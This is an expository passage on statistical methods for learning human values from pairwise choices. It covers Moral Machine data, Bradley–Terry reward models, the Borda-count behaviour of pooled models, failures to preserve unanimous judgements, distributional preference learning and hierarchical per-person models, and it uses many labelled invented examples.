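Random slips make a preference look weaker but cannot reverse it unless people slip more than half the time. The invented Communities A and B rank the child at opposite ends, so slips cannot explain their disagreement, though they could produce some of the differences in how strongly real countries favour the young. It is safer to compare ratios of weights, such as the weight on a child divided by that on an additional adult. More slips shrink both weights, so the ratio changes much less than either weight alone.

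### Errors in the model that look like noise

A simple model will fail to predict many of people's choices. Some of these are slips, but others may follow a rule that the model leaves out. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) looked for such rules in 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

The researchers started with a model that had 22 parameters: a weight for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network that received the same information and could combine it in any way. All accuracies in the table except the last are for decisions they had kept out of training.

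| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Character weights and the two penalties | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The network beat the simpler starting model by only 1.2 percentage points, but across millions of decisions that gap indicates that people were following patterns the starting model could not express. On small samples the network did worse than the starting model. A flexible model is therefore a poor way to find out what people value in a country with few respondents.

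The last row gives a rough limit on the accuracy of any model that is given the dilemma but no information about the person. The researchers calculated this limit on the same choices it predicts, so the true limit may be lower. About one choice in five goes against the majority in the same dilemma. A better description of the dilemma cannot explain these choices, so they must come from differences between people or from changes within one person.

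To find patterns the simple model had missed, the researchers looked at where it disagreed with the network rather than where it disagreed most with the data. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but only 11% to 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas. The simple model and the network both predicted less than 20%, so the 99.4% figure was probably an error in the data. A researcher who trusted the data would have added a rule to explain it.

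The largest gaps between the simple model and the network were more informative. Many involved a car heading for a person who was crossing illegally, with an animal crossing legally on the other side. Most respondents had the car swerve to save the person. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Respondents seemed to follow a rule of saving humans over animals, regardless of the crossing signal. The researchers added this rule and others over four rounds, until the simple model also reached 76.8%.

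They then tested three of the patterns in new, preregistered experiments. When choosing between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. When no signal showed who had the right to cross, they gave women and athletes the benefit of the doubt more readily than men and large people. They were also more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of those who did so with an adult, although one of the four differences predicted for this pattern did not appear. This last pattern contradicts a linear value function, which assumes that a child has the same weight whoever else is in the road.

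A model can produce a false difference between groups when it leaves out a pattern in their judgments. Suppose two communities both excuse children who cross illegally alone, but not children who cross illegally with an adult. If one community judges mostly lone children and the other mostly children with adults, a linear model will give children a higher weight in the first community. The Moral Machine reduces this risk by generating its dilemmas at random, but the risk remains in datasets of chatbot conversations, where people often choose their own topics.

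### Different values or different beliefs

People in countries with weaker legal institutions tend to be more tolerant of jaywalkers, but the pattern is modest, with correlations of about 0.3 for both the rule of law and national income. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there are more tolerant because they are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. If so, the respondents may simply not see crossing on a red light as a sign of recklessness, rather than having any special sympathy for rule-breakers.

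In a hypothetical example, a respondent penalizes a jaywalker by the product of two numbers: how much the respondent holds recklessness against a person, and how likely they think someone who crosses on red is to be reckless. Researchers can infer only this product from the respondent's choices about crashes.

| Invented country | Penalty inferred from choices | If only beliefs differ | If only values differ |
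|---|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions | 0.8 | 0.8 × 100% | 0.8 × 100% |
| Weak institutions | 0.4 | 0.8 × 50% | 0.4 × 100% |

Both explanations fit the choices perfectly, but they have different implications for how a car should treat jaywalkers. If only beliefs differ, people in the second country may want stricter treatment once they start to obey the signals, but if only values differ, better compliance would not change what they want.

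Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person values, and a planner p, which is everything that leads from those values to actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour π is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

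p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. By the theorem, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

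A member of Community B, for example, spares an older person before a child. This person may value older people more, but the same choices could also come from someone who values nothing and merely acts this way, a perfectly rational person who values making exactly these choices, or someone who values children most and always does the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd-sounding alternatives when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The absurd explanations are among the shortest because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the values and the planner also leaves the length almost unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two results, assuming a reasonable programming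 language. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic explanations are longer because they have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

In a more ordinary case, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely combination of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action.

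Most people would consider the matter settled if they watched Alice play when she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but they point out that such an observer already assumes a lot about how people pursue their goals. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone.

The normative assumptions in the linear Bradley–Terry model exclude all three absurd explanations. The model assumes that people choose what they value more often than what they value less, which excludes a person who always chooses what they value less. It also implies that a person who valued nothing would choose at random. And because value depends only on features such as age and number, the model excludes a person who values the act of making particular choices. However, it treats every mistake as random. If respondents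 in one country regularly overlooked the traffic signal in the drawings, a researcher using the model would conclude that they did not mind jaywalking. Other researchers have modelled specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with people's preferences. This helps when the researcher already knows which bias to look for.

Comparing the values of two groups does not require a full theory of human reasoning. If both groups hold the same beliefs and make the same kinds of mistakes, a difference in their choices must come from their values. The jaywalking result may not meet that condition, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could tell a random half of the respondents in each country that nearly everybody in the dilemma's city obeys the signals. If the gap between countries is narrower in that half, beliefs explain part of it. The test still assumes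 that respondents accept what they are told and apply it in similar ways.

People's ideas of good reasoning also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer who dismisses some of a community's choices as mistakes may therefore be replacing that community's values with the standards of the designer's own culture.

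## Fitting one value function to everybody

Suppose Communities A and B disagree because they value a child differently, and not because of noise, framing or beliefs. A researcher can still pool their choices, leave out who made them, and fit a single Bradley–Terry model. The fitted model is coherent by construction, and its ranking follows the Borda count, although the training procedure includes no explicit voting rule.

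### Why pooled scores rank outcomes by Borda score

The Borda score of an outcome is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks outcomes by Borda score under three conditions. The data must be unlimited, so that the recorded share for each pair matches the share in the population. Every pair must come up equally often. The fitting procedure must be able to change each outcome's score without changing any other.

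Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take one pair, A and B. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let q be the share that the model predicts from the difference between the two scores. The average penalty for this pair is

penalty = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The derivative of this penalty with respect to A's score is q − p. The fit therefore improves if we lower A's score when the model predicts too many choices of A, or raise it when the model predicts too few.

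A's score affects every pair that includes A. At the best fit, no small change in that score can reduce the total penalty, so the rates for all these pairs must add up to zero. Therefore

sum of predicted shares for A = sum of observed shares for A

Dividing both sides by the number of alternatives shows that A's average predicted share equals its Borda score. The model can be wrong about every pair, but its errors for each outcome cancel out.

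Now suppose the model gives A a higher score than B. Against any third outcome, it predicts a larger share for A than for B, because A's lead over that outcome is bigger. When A and B are compared directly, it predicts more than half for A. A's average predicted share is therefore higher than B's, and so is its Borda score. If the model gives A and B equal scores, their averages are equal too. The model's scores therefore rank all outcomes in the same order as the Borda scores.

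The best-fitting scores may not be finite. If everybody prefers one outcome to all the others, the penalty keeps falling as that outcome's score rises. Developers can avoid this by adding a small penalty for large scores, and the theorem still holds.

According to Halpern and colleagues, part of this result, the equation that balances predicted and observed shares, appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. Bradley and Terry found the equation again in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. These authors assumed that the shares really came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to training language models.

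### What the pooled model learns from two communities

Community A, with 55% of the population, ranks the child first, then the older person and the passenger, while Community B ranks the older person first, then the passenger and the child. If all three pairs come up equally often, the pooled model has this solution, with the child's score set to zero:

| Outcome | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
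| Older person | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| Child | 0.55 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The older person, for example, gets 45% of the choices against the child and 100% against the passenger, which averages 72.5%. The fitted scores then lead to these predictions:

| Invented comparison | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Child over older person | 55% | 37% |
| Child over passenger | 55% | 73% |
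| Older person over passenger | 100% | 82% |

The model underestimates how often people spare the child by 18 points in one comparison and overestimates it by 18 points in another, consistent with the proof. It ranks the older person first, the child second and the passenger third, an order that nobody in either community holds. It also predicts that most people would spare the older person over the child, when most would spare the child. More data would not correct these errors, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

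The older person comes first because everybody ranks that outcome first or second, while 45% of people rank the child last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong but divided support. Critics of Borda say it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. A designer might reasonably want a compromise, but other voting rules would choose the child. A developer who simply trains a reward model has picked one of these rules without comparing them.

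A group can get its whole ranking adopted if it supplies enough of the data. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) derives a share of the data above which this is guaranteed. In the invented example, the formula gives two-thirds for either community. That threshold is exact here, because the pooled ranking is always the compromise when each community supplies between one-third and two-thirds of the data. These are shares of choices, not of people, so a small group that answers many questions can outweigh a larger one.

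Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the scores work can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in Community A falsely claimed to prefer the passenger to the older person, the older person's Borda score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, and the child would come first with 0.55.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled scores rank outcomes by how much people value them on average if the hidden differences between people are independent from one outcome to the next, follow the same distribution for every outcome, and satisfy a mild technical condition. The invented communities break the second condition, because they disagree far more about the child than about anything else.

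The same researchers construct a case in which one outcome has both majority support and the highest average value, but the pooled model chooses another. Outcome A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Outcome B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and outcome C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value and wins 60% of the choices against each alternative. But B wins 90% of the choices against C, which raises its Borda score to 0.65, above A's 0.60.

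No other method could always recover the average values from anonymous comparisons. If half the population prefers A and half prefers B, people choose A 50% of the time whether one half cares a great deal or hardly at all.

Later training of a language model can magnify small differences between the scores. In the idealised form that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to one, where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give three answers, whose fitted scores are 0.53, 0 and −0.99. With β at 1, it gives the first answer 55% of the time. With β at 5, this rises to 93%, although the population is still divided.

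### The ranking depends on which outcomes researchers compare

If the researcher removes the passenger and compares only the child and the older person, the model reproduces the 55% exactly and ranks the child first, even though nobody has changed their mind about either one.

The child can come first even if the passenger is still among the outcomes. Suppose the researcher randomly draws the two outcomes for each comparison, some more often than others. The child comes first if the passenger makes up less than 10% of the draws, and the older person comes first above that share.

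One could defend this by treating the passenger as a measure of how strongly people feel, but it is a poor measure unless there is a reason to include exactly these outcomes. Community B places the child two ranks below the older person, whereas Community A places the child only one rank above, which might suggest that B's objection deserves more weight. However, the number of ranks between two outcomes depends on which other outcomes the researcher included.

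Near-duplicates cause the same problem. If the researcher adds eight almost identical children to the three original outcomes, and people have no clear preference among the children, each child gets a Borda score of 0.51 and the older person gets 0.505, so the children now rank first. This is likely with language models, because they tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Answers in a crowded region count for less, so adding a paraphrase of an existing answer hardly changes the scores. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity between answers, and different measures can give different weights.

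### A majority cycle, and what a poor fit reveals

Three communities of equal size can disagree in a way that leaves the pooled model with no ranking at all.

| Invented community | Share of population | Spare first | Spare second | Spare third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | One third | Child | Passenger | Older person |
| Community 2 | One third | Passenger | Older person | Child |
| Community 3 | One third | Older person | Child | Passenger |

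Two-thirds of people prefer the child to the passenger, two-thirds prefer the passenger to the older person, and two-thirds prefer the older person to the child, which forms a majority cycle. Each outcome wins 67% of the choices against one alternative and 33% against the other, so all three have a Borda score of 0.5. The fitted scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

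A small change in the population can break the tie. If Community 1 grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, the Borda scores become 0.505 for the child, 0.50 for the passenger and 0.495 for the older person. The pooled ranking then matches Community 1's, even though 66% of people prefer the older person to the child.

The gap between 50% and 67% can also be used to test the assumption that everybody shares one value function. Three outcomes give three observed shares, but the model can adjust only two score differences, because the third follows from them. If the child's score exceeds the passenger's, and the passenger's exceeds the older person's, the child's lead over the older person must be the sum of the other two leads. In the cycle, a 67% share corresponds to a lead of 0.69. The three leads around the cycle add up to 2.08, whereas they would add up to zero in any single set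 of scores.

A researcher can therefore test whether the gaps between the predicted and observed shares could be due to chance. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the typical sampling error in a share is about five percentage points, so three gaps of 17 points would be very unlikely. Two outcomes provide no independent check, because one difference in value can reproduce any share strictly between 0% and 100%. Three outcomes provide one check, and ten provide 36 if people compare every pair.

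A poor fit alone doesn't prove that people have different values, because they may share a value function but make mistakes in a way that the Bradley–Terry formula describes badly. But some patterns of choices can't be explained by one value function under any formula in which a larger difference in value makes a choice more reliable. In Communities A and B together, most people prefer the child to the older person, and everyone prefers the older person to the passenger. If one value function produced these choices, the child would be even further above the passenger than the older person is, so any such formula would predict that the child beats the passenger almost every time. The child wins only 55% of those choices.

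Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the model describes anyone's values. Suppose half of a population ranks the child first, the older person second and the passenger third, and the other half has the reverse ranking. Each comparison then splits 50–50, so a model that gives all three the same score fits perfectly. Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison from each person cannot distinguish this population from one in which everybody is indifferent. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person provide enough information to recover the different types of people in the population, which is another reason to keep each person's choices linked.

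### Which shared judgements survive pooling

Both original communities prefer the older person to the passenger, and the pooled model preserves that order. It preserves any unanimous preference when every outcome has its own score and the conditions of the Borda theorem hold. Suppose everybody prefers A to B. Anyone who prefers B to some third outcome must also prefer A to it, so A wins at least as many choices as B against every other outcome. A also wins every choice against B, so its Borda score is higher.

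The model still ranks the options in the right order, but it may misstate how strongly people agree. In the invented example, it predicts that 82% of people would spare the older person over the passenger, when all of them would. A system that relied on these predictions would treat a unanimous judgement as contested.

Lin and Brown apply the same reasoning to safety. They consider people who have different goals for a machine but all object so strongly to unsafe behaviour that no goal could justify it. Everybody then prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one, and a pooled model with unlimited data learns to rank them the same way.

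The researchers also trained reward models on simulated tasks in which one group supplied ten times more data than the others. In one task, the majority wanted a robot to stay still, others wanted it to move fast, and everybody wanted it to avoid certain areas. The learned rewards were higher for safe behaviour than for unsafe behaviour, as the theorem predicts. But they also favoured the majority's goal, which hurt performance when the researchers reused the rewards for a new task. The pooled model had learned the shared judgement together with the majority's preferences, and there was no simple way to separate them.

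### How a linear function can lose a unanimous judgement

The argument for unanimity depends on setting each outcome's score independently of the others. Real models rarely do this, because scores set this way can't predict preferences between outcomes that nobody has compared. In a linear value function, changing one weight moves the scores of many outcomes together. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a function can therefore rank outcome B above outcome A even though everybody prefers A.

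In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, 60% of a chatbot's users like jokes and worked examples equally, and the other 40% dislike jokes and do not care about examples. The training data consists mostly of the comparisons in the first two rows, in equal numbers.

| How the first answer differs from the second | Who prefers the first answer | Observed share | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
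| One more joke | The 60% group | 60% | 60% |
| One more joke and one more example | The 60% group | 60% | 60% |
| One joke fewer and two more examples | Both groups | 100% | 40% |

The model reproduces the shares in the first two rows exactly by giving a joke a weight of 0.41 and an example a weight of zero. But these weights also imply that replacing a joke with two examples makes an answer less valuable, though every user would welcome the change. Adding a few comparisons of the third sort doesn't correct this, since with one for every hundred of each other sort, the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

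In this example the model fails because the comparison everyone agrees on rarely comes up. Ge and colleagues show that it can fail even when every pair comes up equally often. They describe each answer by two features and start with three answers that lie far apart. A majority ranks these in one order and the minority in the reverse. The researchers then add a near-copy of each answer, and both groups prefer one of the near-copies to its original. However, the weights that best fit the choices between distant answers score that near-copy slightly below its original. Correcting this would improve the fit for one pair of almost identical answers but worsen it for pairs that differ much more.

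The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and a broad family of similar ones. It also shows that these methods can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when the majorities form no cycle and a linear function could express that ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect set of weights in the published proof, but they say the error can be corrected and the theorem stands.

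Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure by comparing it to a limited budget. When people disagree about a feature, some choices favour more of it and others favour less. A large weight in either direction incurs heavy penalties from the choices that favour the other, so disagreement limits how large the weights can grow. The fitting procedure uses this budget on common comparisons and on comparisons between very different outcomes, because that reduces the total penalty most. A unanimous judgement about a rare or small difference may get none of the budget.

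Hollender and Kraiczy prove that even a more flexible function is not guaranteed to fit the unanimous pair. Polynomials of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous judgement, and so can small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. For each such class of functions, they construct a set of outcomes that is too complicated for it. The polynomial result needs only three voters, two of whom agree with each other.

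Changing the data can help more than changing the function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear model agrees with every unanimous judgement if the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features equally and the two outcomes in each comparison always differ by the same amount. For the invented chatbot, the data would need to include many comparisons that trade jokes against examples. The fitted weights would then be proportional to an average of the two groups' own weights, after scaling these to the same length. That average is about 0.02 for a joke and 0.42 for an example. An answer that both groups prefer also scores higher under the average. The model can still disagree with the majority on some pairs.

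Researchers can also directly require the learned ranking to respect every unanimous judgement. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that considers only rankings that meet this requirement and that a linear function can produce. It fills the places from the top, preferring outcomes that win the most majority contests. At least one ranking always meets both conditions if each person's own ranking comes from some linear function.

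Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. If three outcomes have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear function can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it can never put the middle one first. The researchers add a separate correction to each outcome's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous judgements and as many majority judgements as cycles allow. The size of the correction shows how far people's preferences are from anything the features can express.

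These corrections exist only for outcomes in the dataset, so they cannot help with a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a version that also tries to reduce the mistakes the linear part makes without them. On a dataset of real preferences that records who made each judgement, the linear part violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority judgements than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. It still violated some, and the comparison covers only linear models.

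How much these results matter for large reward models is uncertain. A reward model often ends in a linear layer that combines features computed by the rest of the network, but developers usually train those features too, so Halpern and colleagues treat the linear case as a simplification. They add that perfect unanimity is rare in practice, but that the result matters because unanimity is the clearest agreement a population can show. The theorems apply more directly to models of moral choice with only a few weights, such as the one Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine. However, the Moral Machine's randomised dilemmas are probably more balanced than the comparisons in a typical set of chatbot conversations.

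### Fitting a spread of scores

A single score cannot show whether people agree about an outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, which gives each outcome a range of possible scores and estimates how likely each score is. In one version the range is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. To predict a choice, the model imagines drawing one score for each outcome and picking the higher:

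probability of choosing A over B = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. Another version drops the bell curve and learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions learn from the same anonymous comparisons as a standard reward model, so they can use existing datasets.

This method can describe Communities A and B much better than a single set of scores. Suppose the child has a mean of 0.12 and a spread of 1, while the older person and the passenger have means of 0 and −0.01, each with a spread of 0.002. The model predicts that 55% of people would spare the child over either alternative, and that almost everyone would spare the older person over the passenger. All three predictions match the data. The wide spread also correctly identifies the child as the outcome people disagree about.

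These scores do not determine what the car should do. The child has the highest mean score, so a car that maximised the mean would spare the child. A cautious designer might instead compare the low ends of the ranges, such as the score that each outcome exceeds 99% of the time. That score is about −2.2 for the child and almost zero for the older person, so this car would spare the older person.

To measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

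r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within outcomes)

The result is close to 1 if nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the outcomes, and close to 0 if nearly all of it comes from something missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. For the invented communities, it is about 0.01.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators had judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. These criteria conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, and the pooled data did not include which one an annotator had used. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 for the two together. The other version gave lower values but the same pattern.

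The spread also helped avoid harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick an assistant, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher about 25% of the time. With the ten-score version, comparing the low ends of the ranges reduced this to about 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Comparing the means gave 32%, so the improvement came from using the spread cautiously.

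The researchers made the hidden disagreement stronger than it was in the original data. At first the prompt often indicated which aim applied, because the harmlessness judgements mostly concerned prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite aim. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels only 63% of the time when both applied the same aim. The results show that the method can detect a large conflict between two known aims, which is easier than detecting a subtle difference between cultures.

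The method cannot represent every disagreement. In the bell-curve version, the outcome with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of winning, so no choice of means and spreads can reproduce the cycle among the three communities. The model can match one of the three shares by giving one outcome a very wide spread, but it then predicts about 50% for the other two pairs. When two halves of a population hold opposite rankings, equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are, so the spreads don't measure the disagreement.

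Even when the method finds a wide spread, it cannot distinguish firm disagreement between people from individuals changing their minds, because it doesn't track which choices came from the same person.

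## Fitting a value function for each person and group

If a dataset records which choices each person made, researchers can fit a separate value function to every respondent. But most respondents answer few questions. A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas, while Kim and colleagues' linear value function has 18 weights, so many different sets of weights would explain one person's answers equally well. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that members of a group tend to have similar weights, and they use a hierarchical model to estimate each person's weights and the group's typical weights together.

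### How the hierarchical model works

The model first simplifies the description of each outcome. The raw data contain 24 counts, which cover the 20 characters and factors such as crossing on a red light. A table of zeros and ones converts these into 18 counts of abstract features. For example, an elderly woman adds one each to the counts of old people and females.

The model then assumes that the weights of the people in a group follow a normal distribution in 18 dimensions:

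weights of one person ~ Normal(group's weights, Σ)

The group's weights are the centre of the distribution. Σ is the covariance matrix, an 18-by-18 table. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much members of the group differ on each feature. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much a high weight on one feature tends to go with a high weight on another. Given a person's weights, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice.

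Researchers observe only the choices, so they have to work backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(personal weights, group's weights, Σ | choices) ∝ P(choices | personal weights) × P(personal weights | group's weights, Σ) × P(group's weights) × P(Σ)

The first factor on the right is high when a person's weights explain their answers well. The second is low when those weights lie far from the group's. The last two express what the researchers assume before seeing any data, including that the group's weights are centred on zero.

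The covariances let the model learn about one weight from another. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these two weights have a correlation of 0.8 and the same variance within a group. If a respondent's answers put her weight on infants 0.5 above the group's, the model will estimate that her weight on pregnant women is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 above the group's, even if she has never judged a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it. If she cares about infants but not especially about pregnancy, this estimate will be too high until more answers correct it.

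To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark. They show the weights of three of these Danes, which differ from person to person. The covariance matrix alone contains 18 variances and 153 covariances, so 1,287 yes-or-no answers cannot determine all of it precisely. The researchers' starting assumption, which favours weak correlations, probably influences the result considerably.

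The idea that people and groups share moral weights comes from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017). As Kim and colleagues describe the theory, people acquire abstract moral principles by observing and interacting with those around them. A learner such as a child works out how much others value concepts like kinship or reciprocity, and the preferences and actions of individuals in turn produce the group's norms. Kim and colleagues use a computer as the learner and give it people's answers to dilemmas, though a learner could also use other behaviour, such as moves in a game.

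### What happens to a dissenter with few answers

A hierarchical model moves each person's estimate toward the group's, which statisticians call shrinkage. For a single weight, the estimate is an average of the group's weight and the person's own, in which the more certain number counts for more:

estimate = (group's weight / group variance + own estimate / error variance) / (1 / group variance + 1 / error variance)

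The group variance measures how much members really differ, and the error variance measures how uncertain the estimate from the person's own answers is.

In an invented example, a group gives youth a weight of 1.0, with a variance of 0.25. One member's own answers suggest a weight of 0, with an error variance of 0.5. The model's estimate of that member's weight is (1.0/0.25 + 0/0.5) / (1/0.25 + 1/0.5) = 4/6, or about 0.67. This means the member is modelled as favouring the young, although their own answers showed no such preference.

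Shrinkage can make the estimate for a member who favours older people show a preference for younger people instead. More answers reduce the error variance, so the table also shows the results when each person answers four times as many questions.

| Weight suggested by the person's own answers (invented) | Estimate with few answers | Estimate with four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores age) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
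| −1 (favours older people) | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Shrinking estimates toward the group reduces the average error because, when people answer only a few questions, many unusual results are due to chance. But most of the remaining error is in the estimates for people who really do differ from their group. The model also calculates the uncertainty of each estimate. For the person who favours older people, the estimate of 0.33 has a 95% range of about −0.5 to 1.1, which includes zero, so it is not yet clear which age group this person favours. A system that kept only the 0.33 would lose that uncertainty and treat the dissenter as a mild supporter of the majority.

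Shrinkage is weaker in groups whose members differ more. If the group variance were 1.0 instead of 0.25, the same dissenter would get an estimate of −0.33 even with few answers. The model estimates this variance from the group, so it pulls a lone dissenter's estimate further toward the group average when the other members agree than when the group is divided.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it describes a polarised group badly. Suppose a researcher put Communities A and B into one group, where members of A give a child an extra weight of 1.5 and members of B give −1.5. The average is 0.15, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The model's best estimate for a newcomer who has answered no questions would be near indifference about the child, although nobody in either community is nearly indifferent.

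### Does the group improve predictions?

Kim and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 randomly selected respondents who had completed at least one session. They took samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the remaining five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | The original characters and factors | One set for everybody |
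| Shared feature weights | The 18 abstract features | One set for everybody |
| Separate personal weights | The 18 abstract features | One set per person, estimated alone |
| Hierarchical model | The 18 abstract features | One set per person, estimated together with the group's |

The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently as the sample grew, and the two models with shared weights also improved. The model with separate personal weights did not, because in that model one respondent's answers provide no information about anyone else, and eight answers are too few to estimate 18 weights. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over this model to its modeling of the group, and its advantage over the model with shared feature weights to its modeling of differences between individuals.

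Personal weights are potentially valuable for the one Moral Machine choice in five that goes against the majority view of its dilemma.

Kim and colleagues drew the respondents at random from the whole website and treated each sample as one group, so the test doesn't show that countries are the right groups. The results support combining a person's answers with other people's, whoever they are. To test whether grouping by nationality matters, a researcher could fit the model once with respondents grouped by country and once with the same respondents grouped at random, and compare the predictions.

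### Nationality can hide larger differences

Kim and colleagues write that a group can be a country, a culture or a region. They add that members of a culturally and ethnically homogeneous society can still hold different moral standards, and they cite research on liberals and conservatives.

A group label helps more when the variation between groups is large relative to the variation within them. In the Moral Machine, respondents spare the younger group about 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the country, a range of only about 0.5 in the log-odds used by the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose, for illustration, that countries' average weights on youth have a standard deviation of 0.2, while the weights of people within a country have a standard deviation of 1.0. Nationality then accounts for 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4%, of the variation between people. Shrinking each person's estimated weight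 toward their country's average would give nearly the same result as shrinking it toward the world's. The true share could be larger or smaller.

The choice of group can still greatly change an individual's estimate. For the invented respondent whose own answers suggest a weight of 0 on youth, a national group with an average of 1.0 gives an estimate of 0.67. If the researcher instead uses the respondent's religious community, which has an average of −0.5 and the same variance, the estimate is −0.33, and the model predicts the opposite preference from the same answers.

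A hierarchy with more levels can reduce this problem by placing people within communities and communities within countries, so that the estimates at each level inform those at the level below. Researchers must know in advance which communities matter and record who belongs to them. Without this record, they can try to infer the groups from people's choices, but this works only if the data contain enough information about each person.

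### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Suppose that half of a population has a weight of β on some feature and the other half has exactly the opposite weight, −β. For two options that differ by an amount d on that feature, the share of people who choose the option with more of it is

0.5 × σ(βd) + 0.5 × σ(−βd) = 0.5

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is always 50%, because σ(−βd) = 1 − σ(βd), and an indifferent population gives the same result. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this calculation to prove that one two-way choice per person cannot reveal how values vary across a population, however many people take part.

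The proposed remedy is to let each person choose among three options. In an invented example, people choose among three chatbot replies to a grieving user, which contain no religious language, some, or a lot. In one population, everyone values the three replies equally. In another, each step toward more religious language adds 2 points of value for half the people and subtracts 2 for the other half.

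| Reply chosen | Everybody indifferent | Evenly split population |
|---|---|---|
| No religious language | 33% | 44% |
| Some | 33% | 12% |
| A lot | 33% | 44% |

Any two-way comparison between these replies would give 50% in both populations. The three-way choice distinguishes the populations because the middle reply is nobody's favourite in the split one. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox and others, which shows that such choices can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires a linear value function, options whose features vary enough in every direction, and people's values to be unrelated to the options they see. It also excludes distributions in which extreme weights are too common.

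### Why two comparisons can suffice

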